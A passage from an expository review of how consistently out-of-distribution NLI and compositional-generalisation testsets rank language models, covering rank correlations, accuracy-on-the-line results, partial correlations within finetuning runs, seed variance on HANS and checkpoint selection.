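Agreement between model rankings averaged 0.54 for splits of the two human-written datasets, 0.22 for splits of the two generated datasets, and 0.19 when one split was human-written and the other generated. Sun and colleagues take this as support for testing compositional generalisation on natural language.

This result may reflect SCAN more than generated data in general, since eight of the ten generated splits come from SCAN. COGS is also generated, but of the four datasets, it has the highest average concurrence with other splits (0.36).

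They also asked whether splits disagree because they define compositionality differently. If so, two length splits should agree even when they come from different datasets. But splits of different data made in the same way had an average concurrence of only 0.32, compared with 0.38 for splits of the same data made in different ways, so a shared data source mattered slightly more than a shared definition. Length splits agreed even less, with an average concurrence of 0.16 across the four datasets and a range of −0.09 to 0.54. The three pairs that include SCAN were all close to zero.

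Sun and colleagues also replaced certain words with meaningless strings that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The pretrained models lost a good deal of accuracy, while the models without pretraining did not. Changing some of the vocabulary was enough to lower the concurrence between an original split and its altered version to between 0.23 and 0.69, below the 0.7 mark. If a ranking includes models with and without pretraining, part of their order can depend on which words were in the pretraining data.

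### How the choice of models changes the answer

Benchmarks for general language models seem to rank models more similarly than these testsets do. *Benchmark^2* (2026), for example, reports a τ of 0.85 between two general reasoning benchmarks, and about 0.62 to 0.71 between a set of competition mathematics problems and other mathematics benchmarks. But such figures depend heavily on which models are compared.

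Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, studied benchmark agreement testing with more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models. In this kind of testing, the makers of a new benchmark compare its scores with an established one's to show that it measures the same thing, or something different. They found that two benchmarks can agree well over a wide range of models but poorly over the best few, and that the top three models are almost never in the same order on different benchmarks.

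τ gives every pair of models the same weight, so it is high for a group with many pairs of unequal strength. A very strong model beats a very weak one on nearly any test, so that pair almost always adds to the agreement. Two similar models can easily change places, either by chance or because one of them suits a particular test.

Suppose there are five weak models and five strong ones. Both testsets rank every strong model above every weak one, but the order within each group is random on each testset. The order of two models of similar strength on one testset therefore doesn't help predict their order on the other. Of the 45 pairs of models, the testsets agree on all 25 that contain one weak and one strong model, and by chance on about half of the other 20. τ is then about (35 − 10)/45 = 0.56, which looks like moderate agreement.

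Perlitz and colleagues compared random groups of models with groups of models ranked next to each other. The testsets' rankings agreed less for the adjacent models, and this difference grew as the groups got smaller.

In the NLI results, for example, OLMo2 13B barely learned MNLI from 128 examples and comes last on both SNLI and HANS, so all six model pairs that include it count as agreement between those testsets. Leaving it out lowers τ from 0.62 to 0.47, even though the testsets are the same.

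More test data can help separate similar models. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, derives how the rankings from two independent benchmarks converge as both grow. The expected disagreement eventually shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends only on the two models that are hardest to tell apart. But more data helps only if both benchmarks would favour the same model with enough data, and there is no sign that SciTail and PAWS would do so for OPT and OLMo2.

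τ is also less reliable when it is computed from few models. In the data of Perlitz and colleagues, the standard deviation of τ across random selections of models approached 0.25 for small groups, and for one pair of chat benchmarks τ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. They recommend choosing at least ten models at random from the whole range of quality, and reporting τ separately for groups of models of similar quality. The comparisons above each have only six or seven models, so any single τ is rough. The averages over testset pairs are more reliable, but by less than the number of pairs suggests, because every pair uses the same few models.

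Sun and colleagues compared models that differ widely in quality, from T5 down to networks without pretraining. That range should have raised the concurrence between testsets, but it was still only 0.22. Six similar models would probably have produced an even lower value.

### How the measure changes the answer

Pearson's correlation is the usual alternative to τ. It uses the scores themselves and measures how close they come to a straight line, so a gap of 20 points counts for more than a gap of one. Perlitz and colleagues found that the two measures rose and fell together across their benchmarks, but Pearson's was about 0.2 higher. On their fitted line, a τ of 0.7 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.81. The question-answering study used a threshold of 0.8 for both measures, though it is much easier to reach with Pearson's.

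For the seven MNLI-trained models, Pearson's correlation between ANLI and PAWS is 0.89 and τ is 0.71. Most of the Pearson correlation comes from OLMo2 32B, which is far ahead on both testsets. Between SciTail and PAWS, Pearson's correlation is −0.85 and τ is −0.43. The OPT models differ by at most 2.3 points on PAWS, so their order hardly affects Pearson's correlation, but all six of their pairs count fully towards τ. Pearson's correlation is the better guide for SciTail and PAWS because it gives little weight to differences that are probably noise. However, one outstanding model can determine its value, which is a good reason to report both measures.

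Perlitz and colleagues prefer a relative threshold to a fixed one. They measure how well a benchmark and several others each agree with the same reference, and count the benchmark as agreeing unless it falls more than one standard deviation below the others' average. They combine several benchmarks to make the reference, since a single one can be a poor choice. For example, AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, had a τ of 0.82 with one chat benchmark and 0.57 with another. Together with the advice on choosing models, these changes reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

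Perlitz and colleagues point out that even a high and stable correlation has two possible explanations. The benchmarks may measure the same ability, or strong models may simply be good at many things. The results of Sun and colleagues give some reason to suspect the second. In their study, five of the ten pairs of splits that agree most include a random split, which doesn't test compositional generalisation. For example, the ranking on GeoQuery's random split has a concurrence of 0.84 with the ranking on Spider's template split.

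Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. When they tested the models as they were, the benchmarks gave contradictory rankings. When they first finetuned every model on the same data for each benchmark, the rankings largely agreed, even within one model family. That finetuning makes each benchmark an in-domain test. Models may therefore have a fairly consistent order in-domain, and some of the agreement between OOD testsets may only reflect that order.

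## Do scores on different testsets rise and fall together once in-domain accuracy is removed?

The best argument for relying on one OOD testset is that in-domain accuracy might determine a model's accuracy everywhere else. A model that scored higher on MNLI would then always score higher on SNLI, HANS and PAWS too. All OOD testsets would rank models in the same order, so a researcher could pick any of them, and would need it only to measure how much accuracy drops. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found consistent in-domain rankings, which makes this idea worth taking seriously.

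### The line in image classification

Most of the evidence for a relation between in-domain and OOD accuracy comes from image models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. For each training dataset, it plotted the models' OOD accuracy against their in-domain accuracy. In most plots, the points fell close to a straight line.

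They stretched both axes with the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy p with the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the distance from 98% to 99% is about eleven times the distance from 50% to 51%. The lines are much less precise without the transform, because plain accuracies bunch up as they approach 100%.

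R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 means every dot lies on the line.

| Training data | OOD testset | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, ten categories) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the original testset | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same categories from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the original testset | 0.996 | 219 |
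| FMoW (satellite images) | later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), pretrained models | cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models without pretraining | cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Models can generalise poorly even when R² is high, because the accuracy they lose on the new data is predictable but often large. On CIFAR-10, training for longer, changing the model's size or using anywhere from 1% to 80% of the training data changed a model's accuracy but kept it on the line. Earlier teams had found similar lines when they rebuilt the testsets of well-known benchmarks, including the question-answering dataset SQuAD, so the pattern isn't confined to images.

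Miller and colleagues also report exceptions, some severe. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of breast cancer tissue, and its OOD images come from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's images. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Adding ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images also weakened the linear relationship (R² = 0.44), although noise with the same covariance as the images largely restored it (R² = 0.93).

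Pretraining can also change how OOD accuracy relates to in-domain accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, finetuned models stayed on the same line as models without pretraining. On iWildCam they followed a different line, so a pretrained model and one without pretraining could have equal in-domain accuracy but quite different OOD accuracy.

### When should a line appear?

Miller and colleagues derive the line from a simple theory. The examples of two classes form two clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, each with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the class of an example x from the sign of θ·x. The probit of its in-domain accuracy is θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

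The OOD data have their centre at αμ + βΔ instead of μ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and their standard deviation is γσ. Putting these into the same expression gives

probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(in-domain accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖

The first part is a straight line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every classifier. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 84% in-domain accuracy gets 76% on the new data, and one with 97.7% gets 92%. The last part is the classifier's deviation from the line, which depends on the angle between its weights and Δ. A random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so the deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows.

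This argument works only if Δ is unrelated to the classifiers, and Miller and colleagues point out two ways this can fail. Someone who knows the models can choose a Δ that hurts them, and the relation can then be far from linear. Pretraining data can also contain information about Δ, which can lift pretrained models above the line.

Both cases are realistic for finetuned language models. ANLI's examples were written to fool particular models, and HANS tests shortcuts that NLI models were expected to follow. Every model in the comparison by Boglioni and colleagues was also pretrained on text that may resemble some testsets more than others. The theory gives little reason to expect a line in these cases, least of all for challenge sets.

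### When better in-domain means worse elsewhere

A shortcut can push in-domain and OOD accuracy in opposite directions. Suppose a model that reads both sentences properly is right on 80% of pairs everywhere, while following a shortcut gives the right answer on 90% of in-domain pairs and 40% of OOD pairs. A model that follows the shortcut on a random share s of pairs then scores 80 + 10s percent in-domain and 80 − 40s percent OOD, so it loses four points OOD for every point it gains in-domain.

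Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this for linear regression in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Adding a feature whose relation to the answer changes enough between the two datasets lowers the in-domain error and raises the OOD error. They also looked for this trade-off in real data, because earlier large studies had reported none.

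Their main experiment used Camelyon17. They took ten copies of an image network that differed only in pretraining seed, and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). This produced 1,000 classifiers. For most of the ten copies, training for more epochs slightly raised in-domain accuracy but lowered accuracy on data from the new hospital.

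The in-domain differences were tiny, so the team also trained groups of 24 last layers together, with a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies. On several copies, OOD accuracy rose with in-domain accuracy up to a point, then fell as in-domain accuracy kept rising.

Teney and colleagues then showed how a study could miss this. They kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and put all ten copies in one plot. The falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical streak of models with similar in-domain accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Overall OOD accuracy differed so much between copies that it hid the smaller trend within each one.

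The falling trend also appeared among the ordinary classifiers, so it doesn't depend on training 24 last layers with a diversity penalty, which nobody does in practice. The team also found inverse correlations, to different extents, on four of five further datasets using only standard training methods, so the pattern isn't limited to Camelyon17, which Miller and colleagues had already listed as an exception. The team admits that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are.

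In their review of earlier work, Teney and colleagues see a clear inverse pattern in Gokhale and colleagues' (2022) results on three NLI benchmarks. Gokhale and colleagues' question-answering experiments, where training and test data differ less, show a positive pattern. Teney and colleagues also cite McCoy, Min and Linzen's finding that copies of BERT with similar MNLI scores vary widely on HANS. This is weaker evidence for an inverse pattern than they suggest, because it shows that in-domain accuracy fails to predict the HANS score, but not that the two move in opposite directions.

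Results supporting the line have continued to appear. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) finetuned 100 pretrained image models and found that in-domain and OOD accuracy were highly correlated once in-domain accuracy was high enough. Above that level, choosing a model by in-domain accuracy alone gave nearly the best OOD accuracy available.

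This is compatible with the falling trends. Naganuma and colleagues compared many pretrained models, and the best scored up to 22.7 points higher OOD than a standard model trained with the best special algorithm. Differences that large can easily hide a trade-off of a point or two within each model. In-domain accuracy may therefore be a good guide for choosing between pretrained models but a poor one for deciding how long to finetune the chosen model.

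Pooling different test examples can hide a falling trend, just as pooling different models can. *Aggregation Hides Out of Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) introduces OODSelect, a gradient-based method that searches an OOD testset for examples on which the usual positive correlation between in-domain and OOD accuracy fails. On widely used benchmarks, it found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the testset, in which higher in-domain accuracy predicted lower OOD accuracy.

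If accuracy rises from 70% to 90% on one half of a testset and falls from 60% to 50% on the other, overall accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, so a plot of the overall scores shows only an increase. A search for subsets where accuracy falls will also find some by chance, so the result is convincing only to the extent that the trend also holds for models not used in the search. HANS doesn't require such a search because it is already split into two halves, one where the shortcuts work and one where they fail.

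A perfect line can also appear merely because the testset shares the training data's shortcuts. Models that rely on those shortcuts and models that don't can then all fall on the line.

### Is there a line in the NLI scores?

The preprint by Boglioni and colleagues reports scores for seven models finetuned on 128 MNLI examples. The table gives the R² of a straight line that predicts accuracy on each OOD testset from MNLI accuracy. These R² values are not in the paper. They come from its published averages, in plain percentages without the probit transform. The last column excludes OLMo2 13B because it barely learned MNLI and lies far from the other models.

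| OOD testset | R², seven models | R², without OLMo2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| RTE | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| HANS | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SciTail | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ANLI | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| WNLI | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| PAWS | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In-domain accuracy predicts SNLI scores very well, and RTE and HANS scores fairly well. It predicts SciTail scores poorly, and ANLI, WNLI and PAWS scores hardly at all. Seven models is a small sample, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.02 is too wide for sample size to explain.

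Despite the low values, in-domain accuracy is still relevant within a family. PAWS accuracy rises with MNLI accuracy among the three OLMo2 models and among the four OPT models, which score below chance on PAWS, but the OLMo2 line is much higher. Pretrained models also had their own line on iWildCam, but all seven language models here are pretrained, so the line seems to depend on which pretraining they had.

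On SciTail, OPT's scores rise with MNLI accuracy, while OLMo2's fall slightly, from 57.0% for the model with the lowest MNLI accuracy to 53.7% for the one with the highest. This drop may not be another inverse correlation, because the scores vary by more than this from run to run, and OLMo2's SciTail scores rise with in-domain accuracy when the training data is SNLI.

### How partial correlation works

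In-domain accuracy leaves much of the variation in testset scores unexplained, but this unexplained variation could still be correlated across testsets. Two testsets might reward the same additional skill, so that a model that scores higher on one than its in-domain accuracy predicts would also do so on the other. Boglioni and colleagues test for this with partial correlation.

They apply it to the checkpoints of one model instead of to a group of models. Within a single training run, the model's size and pretraining stay the same, so neither can explain why two testsets agree. The procedure is:

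1. At each checkpoint t, measure the in-domain accuracy s(t) and the accuracy on each OOD testset, a(t) for testset A and b(t) for testset B.
2. For each OOD testset, fit a regression that predicts its accuracy from in-domain accuracy. Call the predictions f_A(s(t)) and f_B(s(t)).
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual scores. The differences are the residuals, e_A(t) = a(t) − f_A(s(t)) and e_B(t) = b(t) − f_B(s(t)). A positive residual means that the checkpoint did better on that testset than its in-domain accuracy would suggest.
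4. Correlate the two lists of residuals. The partial correlation is ρ(A, B) = corr(e_A, e_B), where corr is Pearson's correlation.

In an invented run with four checkpoints, the regression lines are f_A = 20 + 0.5s and f_B = 28 + 0.4s.

| Checkpoint | In-domain | A | Predicted A | Residual A | B | Predicted B | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 51 | 50 | +1 | 51 | 52 | −1 |
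| 2 | 70 | 54 | 55 | −1 | 57 | 56 | +1 |
| 3 | 80 | 59 | 60 | −1 | 61 | 60 | +1 |
| 4 | 90 | 66 | 65 | +1 | 63 | 64 | −1 |

Scores on both OOD testsets, A and B, rise at every checkpoint, and their raw correlation is +0.92. But whenever A's score is above the score predicted from in-domain accuracy, B's is below its predicted score by the same amount, so the partial correlation is −1.

With straight-line regressions, three ordinary correlations are enough to get the same answer:

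ρ(A, B) = (r_AB − r_A r_B) / √((1 − r_A²)(1 − r_B²))

Here r_AB is the raw correlation between the testsets, and r_A and r_B are their correlations with in-domain accuracy, 0.984 and 0.976. If A and B were related only through in-domain accuracy, r_AB would equal the product of r_A and r_B, which is 0.961. It is only 0.922, so the partial correlation is negative even though the raw correlation is high.

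The example also shows a weakness of partial correlation, which ignores the size of the residuals. The correlation here is −1, but the residuals are only one percentage point, so for most practical purposes a researcher would be right to treat A and B as interchangeable in this run. The spread of the residuals should therefore appear next to the correlation.

The result also depends on fitting a straight line. Scores on testset A rise faster and faster as in-domain accuracy grows, while scores on B rise more and more slowly. A smooth curve fits each set of scores exactly, leaving no residuals to correlate. The correlation of −1 arises only because the two curves bend in opposite directions, so it isn't evidence that the testsets conflict beyond what in-domain accuracy explains.

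For this reason, Boglioni and colleagues used a generalised additive model (GAM) for the results in the main part of their preprint. With a single predictor, this amounts to fitting a smooth curve. They repeated the analysis with straight lines and found only minor differences, so bends like those in the example don't seem to account for their results.

### Correlations within finetuning runs

Many of the raw OOD accuracies seem to rise and fall together during finetuning. Boglioni and colleagues find this most obvious for OPT 30B trained on SNLI. But in-domain accuracy moves with the OOD accuracies, at least to some extent, so the researchers remove its effect before drawing conclusions.

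The preprint's partial correlations show no general pattern. There are 294 of them for the 128-example runs alone (21 pairs of testsets, seven models and two training corpora), and more for the runs with 32 and 64 examples. The same pair of testsets can have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and the sign can also differ between pairs within a single model.

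When Boglioni and colleagues average the partial correlations over all pairs of testsets, the average doesn't grow with model size and differs little between models trained on MNLI and models trained on SNLI. They also see no clear trend by model family. They conclude that the partial correlation between two testsets depends on the model and the training data.

They report little difference between training on MNLI and training on SNLI, yet say that the correlation depends on the training set. These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true if the correlations for individual pairs of testsets change while the average stays the same. Two pairs at +0.6 and −0.6 have the same average as two pairs at zero, so a stable average is weak evidence that the training data doesn't matter.

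### How reliable are these correlations?

Checkpoints from one run aren't independent. Each starts from the weights of the one before, so a model that is unusually good on PAWS at one step is probably still unusually good at the next. Many checkpoints can therefore amount to few independent observations. A common approximation for the effective number of observations in two series of n values is n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab), where a and b are the correlations between neighbouring values in each series. With 100 checkpoints and a = b = 0.9, that is about 10. Two unrelated lists of 100 independent values have a correlation above 0.2 or below −0.2 only about 5% of the time. With 10 values, the same threshold is about 0.6, so even a fairly strong correlation within one run could be due to chance. The problem is probably worse for OLMo2 than for OPT, because OPT's OOD scores oscillate more during training.

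Pooling three runs is of limited help. Boglioni and colleagues fit one regression to all three, so a run that is better than the others on both A and B has positive residuals on both at most of its checkpoints. Differences between runs can be large. After MNLI training, OPT 30B's three runs have a spread of 5.9 points in in-domain accuracy and 14.2 points in SNLI accuracy. If differences between runs are larger than the changes within them, each correlation is effectively based on little more than three data points. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation above 0.9 or below -0.9 in 29% of cases.

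Scores near chance also weaken the measured correlation. If a model never learns anything useful for PAWS, its accuracy stays around 50% throughout the run, the regression predicts about 50%, and the residuals are mostly noise. If half of the variance in each list of residuals is independent noise, a true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to 0.4 on average. If nine tenths is noise, it shrinks to 0.08, and any one sample is almost as likely to show a negative correlation as a positive one.

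Of the 21 pairs of testsets, 15 include WNLI, ANLI or PAWS, where all the OPT models are near chance. When a pair correlates positively in OLMo2 32B and negatively in an OPT model, the reason may only be that the OPT model never learned one of the two tasks well enough for its residuals to be meaningful.

Very high in-domain accuracy also causes a problem. When finetuned on SNLI, OPT 30B and OLMo2 32B reach 96% and 98% in-domain accuracy, after which it barely changes between checkpoints. Regressing out in-domain accuracy then removes almost nothing, so the partial correlation for that part of the run is close to the raw correlation.

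A correlation within a run measures whether one model does unexpectedly well on A and B at the same checkpoints. To choose between models, a researcher needs to know whether the models that do unexpectedly well on A also do so on B, which even a perfectly measured within-run correlation doesn't show. Applying the same formula to the seven MNLI-trained models instead of to checkpoints gives an idea of how the two correlations differ. These values were again calculated from the published averages, with straight-line regressions.

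| Pair of testsets | Correlation across models | After removing in-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI and RTE | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| ANLI and PAWS | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| SciTail and PAWS | −0.85 | −0.93 |

SNLI and RTE rank models very similarly, but in-domain accuracy accounts for practically all of that similarity. Once in-domain accuracy is removed, ANLI and PAWS still rank models similarly, and SciTail and PAWS still rank them differently.

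The residuals in that last pair are much larger than those in the invented example. OPT 30B scores 6.8 points higher on SciTail than its MNLI accuracy predicts, and 3.5 points lower on PAWS. OLMo2 32B scores 13.5 points lower than predicted on SciTail and 14.6 points higher on PAWS. These gaps come from differences between model families, which can't show up within a run because each run involves only one family. SciTail and PAWS could therefore have a positive partial correlation in every run, even if one family beats its predicted score on SciTail and another does so on PAWS.

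### Which conclusions hold up?

The least secure claim is that the relation between two testsets changes from one model to another. Mixed signs with no trend by model size would be expected if the relation did change, but also if the correlations were weak and the measurements noisy. Computing the correlation separately for each run could distinguish these explanations. If the sign for a pair of testsets stayed the same across several new runs of OLMo2 32B and was reliably different for OPT 30B, the difference would be a property of the models. Boglioni and colleagues pooled the runs, which makes this comparison impossible.

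The results are better evidence against the idea that, beyond in-domain accuracy, models have a single ability to generalise that raises all their OOD scores together. If they had one, most pairs of testsets should correlate positively, at least for models scoring well above chance, because noise would weaken the correlations but wouldn't systematically turn them negative. Boglioni and colleagues found no such tendency towards positive correlations. Anyone who wants to use one testset in place of another therefore has to show that the two agree for the model being tested.

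One argument for using a single testset assumes that in-domain accuracy predicts every OOD score. In the NLI results, in-domain accuracy predicts SNLI scores almost perfectly but is almost no help in predicting scores on ANLI, WNLI or PAWS, so the argument fails regardless of the partial correlations.

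## How much do the scores depend on the training run and the checkpoint?

In-domain accuracy can fail to predict OOD accuracy even among copies of one model finetuned on the same data. Chance details, such as the order of the training examples, can determine how well a copy does on a challenge set. The score also depends on which checkpoint the researcher picks.

### A hundred copies of BERT

For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues finetuned 100 copies of BERT-base on MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and went through the same training data three times. They differed only in the output layer's random starting weights and the order of the examples.

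On MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 copies labelled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples correctly and the same 526 incorrectly.

The results on HANS were very different. The table shows percent accuracy for each of its three shortcuts, separately for examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails.

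| Shortcut | Shortcut works: range | Shortcut fails: range | Shortcut fails: mean | Shortcut fails: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 93–98 | 5–55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence | 98–100 | 1–14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent | 96–100 | 3–24 | 13 | 4 |

Most of the variation is in the lexical overlap examples, and some sentence types vary even more. "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" doesn't entail "The doctors saw the manager", and accuracy on pairs with a prepositional phrase like this one ranged from 4% to 76%. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, the range was 0% to 66%. But no copy got more than 4% on passive sentences. A single run would have shown that BERT fails on passives, but depending on the run, it could have suggested either that BERT usually handles prepositional phrases or that it almost never does.

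McCoy and colleagues think that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, so a model ends up with one of them by chance. Very few MNLI pairs contradict the overlap rule, which is consistent with this explanation. They also suspect, but didn't test, that the copies would have varied more if each had been pretrained from scratch. BERT-base is long out of date, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

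### Why HANS scores vary more than MNLI scores

In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) looked for the source of this variation. They trained eight NLI models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, ten times each and tested them on three standard sets and twelve sets that probe particular abilities or weaknesses.

A small testset gives noisier scores than a large one, so the researchers adjusted for size. They divided the standard deviation of a model's accuracy on a testset by the standard deviation of its accuracy on MNLI, then multiplied by the square root of the ratio of the testset's size to MNLI's. For BERT-base on HANS, this gives (1.51/0.24) × √(30,000/9,815) ≈ 11. The highest value was 27, for RoBERTa-large on a set of examples about numbers. If the models' errors on different examples were unrelated, and about as random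 on each set, all these values would be close to 1.

The errors turned out to be strongly related. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy is the average of the N values of Cᵢ, and its variance across runs has two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

where the second sum covers every pair of examples i < j. The first part comes from answers that change independently from run to run, and in a large testset such changes mostly cancel out. The second part comes from answers that change together, which don't cancel. These are the square roots of the variances for BERT-base, in percentage points:

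| Testset | Total | Independent changes | Changes that occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Stress Test, numbers | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
| EQUATE, natural text | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| EQUATE, synthetic text | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

On HANS, more than 99% of the variance comes from examples whose answers change together. Zhou and colleagues trace this to templates, which produce many sentences with similar structure and vocabulary. One of their most closely linked pairs involves two sentence types. In one, "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" entails "The author encouraged the lawyer". In the other, "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" doesn't entail "The senators supported the manager". Their covariance is 0.278, the highest possible with ten runs, which means that five runs got both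 examples right and five got both wrong.

Adding more examples from the same templates hardly reduces the variation in accuracy between runs. Suppose that the model gets each example right in half of the runs, and that the correlation between its correctness on any two examples is 0.1. The standard deviation of the accuracy is then 15.9 points with 1,000 examples and 15.8 points with a million. If the examples were uncorrelated, it would fall from 1.6 points to 0.05.

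An overall score can also hide much of the variation. Zhou and colleagues found that the best and worst runs differed by only 4 points on HANS as a whole. But the lexical overlap examples where the shortcut fails make up a sixth of HANS, so a 24-point change on them moves the overall score by 4 points.

Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the two parts of the variance separately, alongside the average over several runs. They want future testsets to have more varied wording and syntax, and they suggest checking synthetic examples by hand. The natural and synthetic halves of EQUATE, which tests reasoning about quantities, support the advice about variety, although the halves may also differ in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues still consider unstable testsets useful if researchers report several runs.

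### Changes during a run

Scores can also change a lot within a single run. Zhou and colleagues found smooth training curves for MNLI and SNLI, which resembled the training data, but jagged ones for HANS and the examples about numbers, where two neighbouring checkpoints could have very different scores.

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) reports similar jumps in OPT models finetuned on small samples and tested on the lexical overlap part of HANS. In some runs, accuracy changed sharply after about 75 steps. Changing only the sample of training examples changed the accuracy curve.

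Boglioni and colleagues found the same oscillation in OPT on their own testsets, but OLMo2's curves were relatively stable. They don't explain the difference, and the two model families differ in too many ways to identify the cause from the curves alone.

A smooth curve doesn't mean that another run would give the same result. OLMo2 32B has an average SNLI accuracy of 81.8 ± 24.8 after finetuning on 128 MNLI examples. If 24.8 is the sample standard deviation, one of the three runs must have scored about 53%, barely better than guessing, because no run can score above 100%. The other two then averaged about 96%, so no run scored close to the published average. On MNLI itself, the average is 87.4 ± 12.0, and by the same reasoning, the worst run scored about 75%. If that run was also the one that failed on SNLI, it failed partly because it hadn't learned MNLI well.

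Other models are steady in-domain and still vary elsewhere, as BERT did. These are the spreads over three runs after finetuning on 128 SNLI examples:

| Model | SNLI (in-domain) | MNLI | SciTail | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 94.3 ± 1.3 | 78.2 ± 6.4 | 68.8 ± 13.3 | 54.9 ± 2.4 |
| OPT 30B | 96.1 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 3.9 | 76.8 ± 2.3 | 58.8 ± 5.6 |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0 ± 0.1 | 84.1 ± 5.1 | 60.7 ± 5.8 | 66.7 ± 2.7 |

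For OPT 6.7B, the spread of scores is much larger on SciTail than on HANS. SciTail's sentences don't come from templates, so templates can't be the only source of instability.

### Choosing a checkpoint

When accuracy goes up and down during training, the reported score depends on which checkpoint the researcher keeps. There are three common rules:

- Keep the checkpoint with the best in-domain accuracy. This needs held-out examples from the training dataset.
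- Keep the last one. This needs no extra data, but where training stops is often arbitrary.
- Keep the one with the best accuracy on an OOD testset. This needs labelled OOD examples.

Mosbach and colleagues compared these rules for seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They finetuned each model on ten different samples of 16 examples from MNLI or RTE. When they chose checkpoints by in-domain accuracy, only the largest models did well on HANS. When they chose by accuracy on HANS, smaller models did well too. For example, seven of the ten runs of OPT 2.7B on RTE were at least as accurate on HANS as on RTE. The last checkpoint sometimes did well on HANS after finetuning on RTE, but typically did poorly after finetuning on MNLI.

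We can also use their results to work out how much the rule for choosing a checkpoint matters. They compare finetuning with in-context learning, in which a model sees a few worked examples in its prompt and its weights don't change. In-context learning has no checkpoints, so its baseline is the same whichever rule is used for finetuning, and we can subtract the published differences to find the effect of the rule. Choosing by HANS instead of MNLI raises OPT 30B's HANS accuracy by about 10 points and lowers its MNLI accuracy by four or five points. For OPT 13B, the gain on HANS is only three or four points.

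The rule for choosing checkpoints can change which model looks better. OPT 13B leads OPT 30B on HANS by about four points when checkpoints are chosen on MNLI, but trails by two or three when they are chosen on HANS. Either lead could be luck, but readers of a paper that reported only one of them couldn't tell that the rule mattered. The rule also affects the comparison with in-context learning. For OPT 30B trained on MNLI, finetuning and in-context learning are level on HANS when checkpoints are chosen on MNLI, and finetuning is 10 points ahead when they are chosen on HANS. For OPT 13B, finetuning is ahead under both rules.

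### When a testset becomes a validation set

A validation set is labelled data that researchers use to make choices while developing a model. Anyone who picks a checkpoint by its HANS accuracy is using HANS as a validation set, so that checkpoint's HANS score is no longer a fair test.

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose that 20 checkpoints are equally good, and that their measured scores vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best score will be about 5.6 points above that average. The effect is smaller for real checkpoints, because their scores aren't independent, but it grows with the number of checkpoints and with how much the scores vary.

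Some of the gain may be real, since a model can be better at HANS at one step than at another. Zhou and colleagues tested this by using 80% of each challenge set to choose a checkpoint of BERT-base and the other 20% to score it. Choosing this way instead of on MNLI raised average accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS and from 41.1% to 48.2% on the examples about numbers, but barely changed it on SNLI-hard.

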